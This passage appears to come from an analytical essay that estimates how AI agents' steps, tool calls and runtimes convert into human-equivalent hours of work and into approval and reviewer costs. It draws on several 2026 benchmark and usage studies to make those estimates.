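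A better model doesn't always take fewer steps, though. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared two Nemotron-3 models on the software repairs in SWE-bench, using five ways of managing the model's working memory. Across all five, the median run took 39 to 42 turns with the 30B model and 70 to 74 with the much larger 550B model. The larger model's runs were about 75% longer, while the memory method hardly changed their length. Other parts of the harness matter more, as the earlier comparison of SWE-agent (33 steps) with Agentless (13) suggests, so a company that replaces its harness should treat the old rate as out of date too.

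### Longer tasks take fewer steps per hour

Averaging also fails if the rate changes with task length. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 long computer-use tasks, such as filing an expense claim that requires receipts, bank records and an answer from the user. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 for agents on the original.

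For the short tasks, 30 steps in two minutes is 900 steps per human-equivalent hour, while for the long tasks, 318 steps in 1.6 hours is about 200. A company that measured the rate on the short tasks would expect a typical long one to take 1,440 steps, 4.5 times the actual number. On a power curve through the two points, steps grow as human-equivalent hours to the power 0.6, and so does approval cost if it is proportional to steps. Steps grow more slowly than hours here, whereas they grew faster in the invented example that introduced the change of units.

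Two points can't establish a curve, and these two are rough. Each rate divides an average number of steps by a median human time, and different agents produced the two step counts. The agents also failed most of the long tasks. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with several tool calls combined in each turn, completed 20.6% of them, and agents that did all the work might take more steps. Still, the rate could plausibly fall on long tasks, because people spend much of their time reading documents and deciding what to do, while an agent can read a whole document in one step.

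### Seconds per step and runtime per hour of work

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) tests a guard model that decides whether each of an agent's actions may run, needs a person's approval or must not run. An agent built on GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step over 277 tool-use steps from 50 test cases. The guard model added 1.57 seconds per step, so steps took 42% longer although the agent did the same work.

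Other agents are much slower. Claude Opus 4.6 took about 30 minutes for 100 steps on the web tasks of Jang and colleagues, or 18 seconds per step. The renamed-account run took 22 minutes for 98 actions, or 13 seconds per action. The seven models on the programming tasks took between 14 and 65 seconds per turn, though some of that time went to grading. The rate varies by a factor of about 17 between the fastest and slowest of these agents.

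Much of that range comes from the work and the settings rather than the models. A coding agent's step may include compiling a program or running its tests, and Vrdoljak and colleagues ran every model at a high reasoning setting, which makes each turn longer. The figures therefore don't show that GPT-6 Astra is 17 times slower than GPT-5.5, and a rate measured on one kind of work can't be applied to another.

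Figures for runtime per human-equivalent hour are harder to find. METR knows how long its tasks take people and has run dozens of agents on them, but it doesn't publish exact runtimes because they vary greatly with the company that runs the model and with the agent's setup. It says agents are usually faster than people because they take fewer actions, often writing a program in one go and having less to look up.

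The agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* took between 88.3% and 96.6% less time than people, or 2 to 7 minutes for each hour a person would need. They solved nearly every task by writing programs, even design tasks. Agents that have to click through ordinary software are much slower. At 18 seconds per step, the 318 steps of a typical long task in *OSWorld 2.0* would take 95 minutes, about as long as the task takes a person. This estimate combines the speed of one model with the step count of its successor, on different tasks, so it may be quite inaccurate. But it suggests that an hour of human work can take an agent anywhere from two minutes to an hour, depending on whether it writes programs or uses the screen.

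### Ten days of research in seven units

A single long run can be measured in several units. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good outcomes. A person checked on it once a day. Otherwise, a clock started a fresh session of the main agent, which read its saved notes, decided what to do next, handed the work to other sessions, wrote new notes and chose how long to sleep. The researchers call each awakening a tick.

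| Unit | Count | Amount per request to the person (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 10 | 0.4 |
| Days under the clock | 8 | 0.3 |
| Ticks | 211 | 8.4 |
| Context resets | 47 | 1.9 |
| Experiments | about 40 | 1.6 |
| Worker sessions | 438 | 17.5 |
| GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics chip) | 2,215 | 89 |

The agent referred 25 matters to the person, including nine decisions that only the person could make. These requests resemble approvals, but the agent's instructions determined when to make them. At a context reset, the main agent lost its working memory and had to continue from its notes.

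Nijkamp and colleagues define the length of a long project in actions, in tokens, or in elapsed time "at a given action rate". The last definition assumes a fixed rate, but the rate varied in their own project. The agent chose how long to sleep, so the average of 55 minutes between ticks partly reflects its decisions. Software could also skip a tick when there was nothing to do. A worker session found a way to cut the time for one step of model training from 958 seconds to 180. With that change, a training run of fixed size that had taken five days would take less than one, but a reviewer would have the same things to check.

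Data from one project also can't separate random variation from drift in the ratios. A second attempt with the same model might need 15 requests to the person or 40, and the ratios in the table would change accordingly. The published tally includes neither tool calls nor an estimate of how long a human researcher would have needed, so it lacks the two units that matter most for a cost curve.

### Actions per instruction in 400,000 sessions

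The largest published sample concerns a different rate, the number of actions an agent takes per user instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four instructions, and each led to about ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred.

The number of actions per instruction differed widely between users. A novice's instruction led to about five actions on average and an expert's to about twelve. Claude judged from the transcript how expert users were in the task at hand, not in programming generally. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users made over 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, and about sixteen when it made over 80% of the decisions about what to do.

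Some of the gap between novices and experts arises because they give the agent different work. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the family of model, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each level of expertise. That compounds to 41% over the four levels from novice to expert, compared with 140% before adjustment. A company that trains its staff to use the agent better should expect its conversion rate to change even if it keeps the same model.

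The report doesn't show how the number of actions per instruction changed over the seven months, although the researchers must have had monthly data to make that adjustment. It does show that the mix of work changed. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of an average session, based on prices for freelance work, rose by 27%. If fixing code takes fewer actions per instruction than other work, the shift away from it would by itself raise the average. With made-up figures of 8 actions for fixing code and 12 for everything else, the average would rise from 10.7 to 11.2, or 5%. Anthropic's earlier study also found that the longest turns nearly doubled in duration during part of this period while the median stayed level, so a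 steady average could hide a large change in the longest runs.

An instruction isn't an approval, and the number of actions per instruction can be far higher on difficult work. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested coding agents in long sessions with a user, apparently simulated by a language model, who kept giving feedback. The sessions averaged about 7 user messages. In one of the longest, the user sent 27 messages and the agent took over 1,000 steps, or at least 37 per message. The user also made 332 tool calls to inspect the agent's work, about one for every three agent steps, a rate that would leave a human reviewer little time for anything else.

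### Rates that nobody has published

No published study appears to give steps per human-equivalent hour for several current models on tasks that people were timed on. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyses 143,209 agent runs, from 125 combinations of model, harness and settings on 971 programming tasks. Each task comes with code, a problem description and a test environment, but apparently no human completion time.

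SWE-bench Verified has both public runs and estimates of human time. The estimates are meant to show how long tasks take people who already know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code, so an agent that takes 40 steps per contractor hour would take 200 to 720 steps per maintainer hour. Steps per hour on SWE-bench Verified therefore can't be compared with a rate based on METR's times without a conversion.

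Data on approvals, reviewer minutes and consequential actions per human-equivalent hour are all missing, and the first two are needed most for a cost curve in hours. The rate of consequential actions can't be reliably calculated by multiplying a model's steps per hour by Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, because that share probably changes with the model too. If a programming task ends with one push to a shared repository, that push is 3% of Astra's 33 steps and 0.6% of Opus's 160, but the number of pushes per hour of human work is the same for both. Consequential actions may therefore convert into human-equivalent hours more steadily than steps do, at least between models that do the same task without unnecessary actions, but nobody seems to have measured this.

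A modest study could measure these rates. Given the scatter in the programming results, 15 tasks are enough to place a model's rate within about 20%. If each task takes a person four hours and four people attempt each one, timing them would take 240 hours of skilled work, which researchers would have to do only once. For each new model, they would need to run the agent on the same 15 tasks with the gates switched on and time the reviewer.
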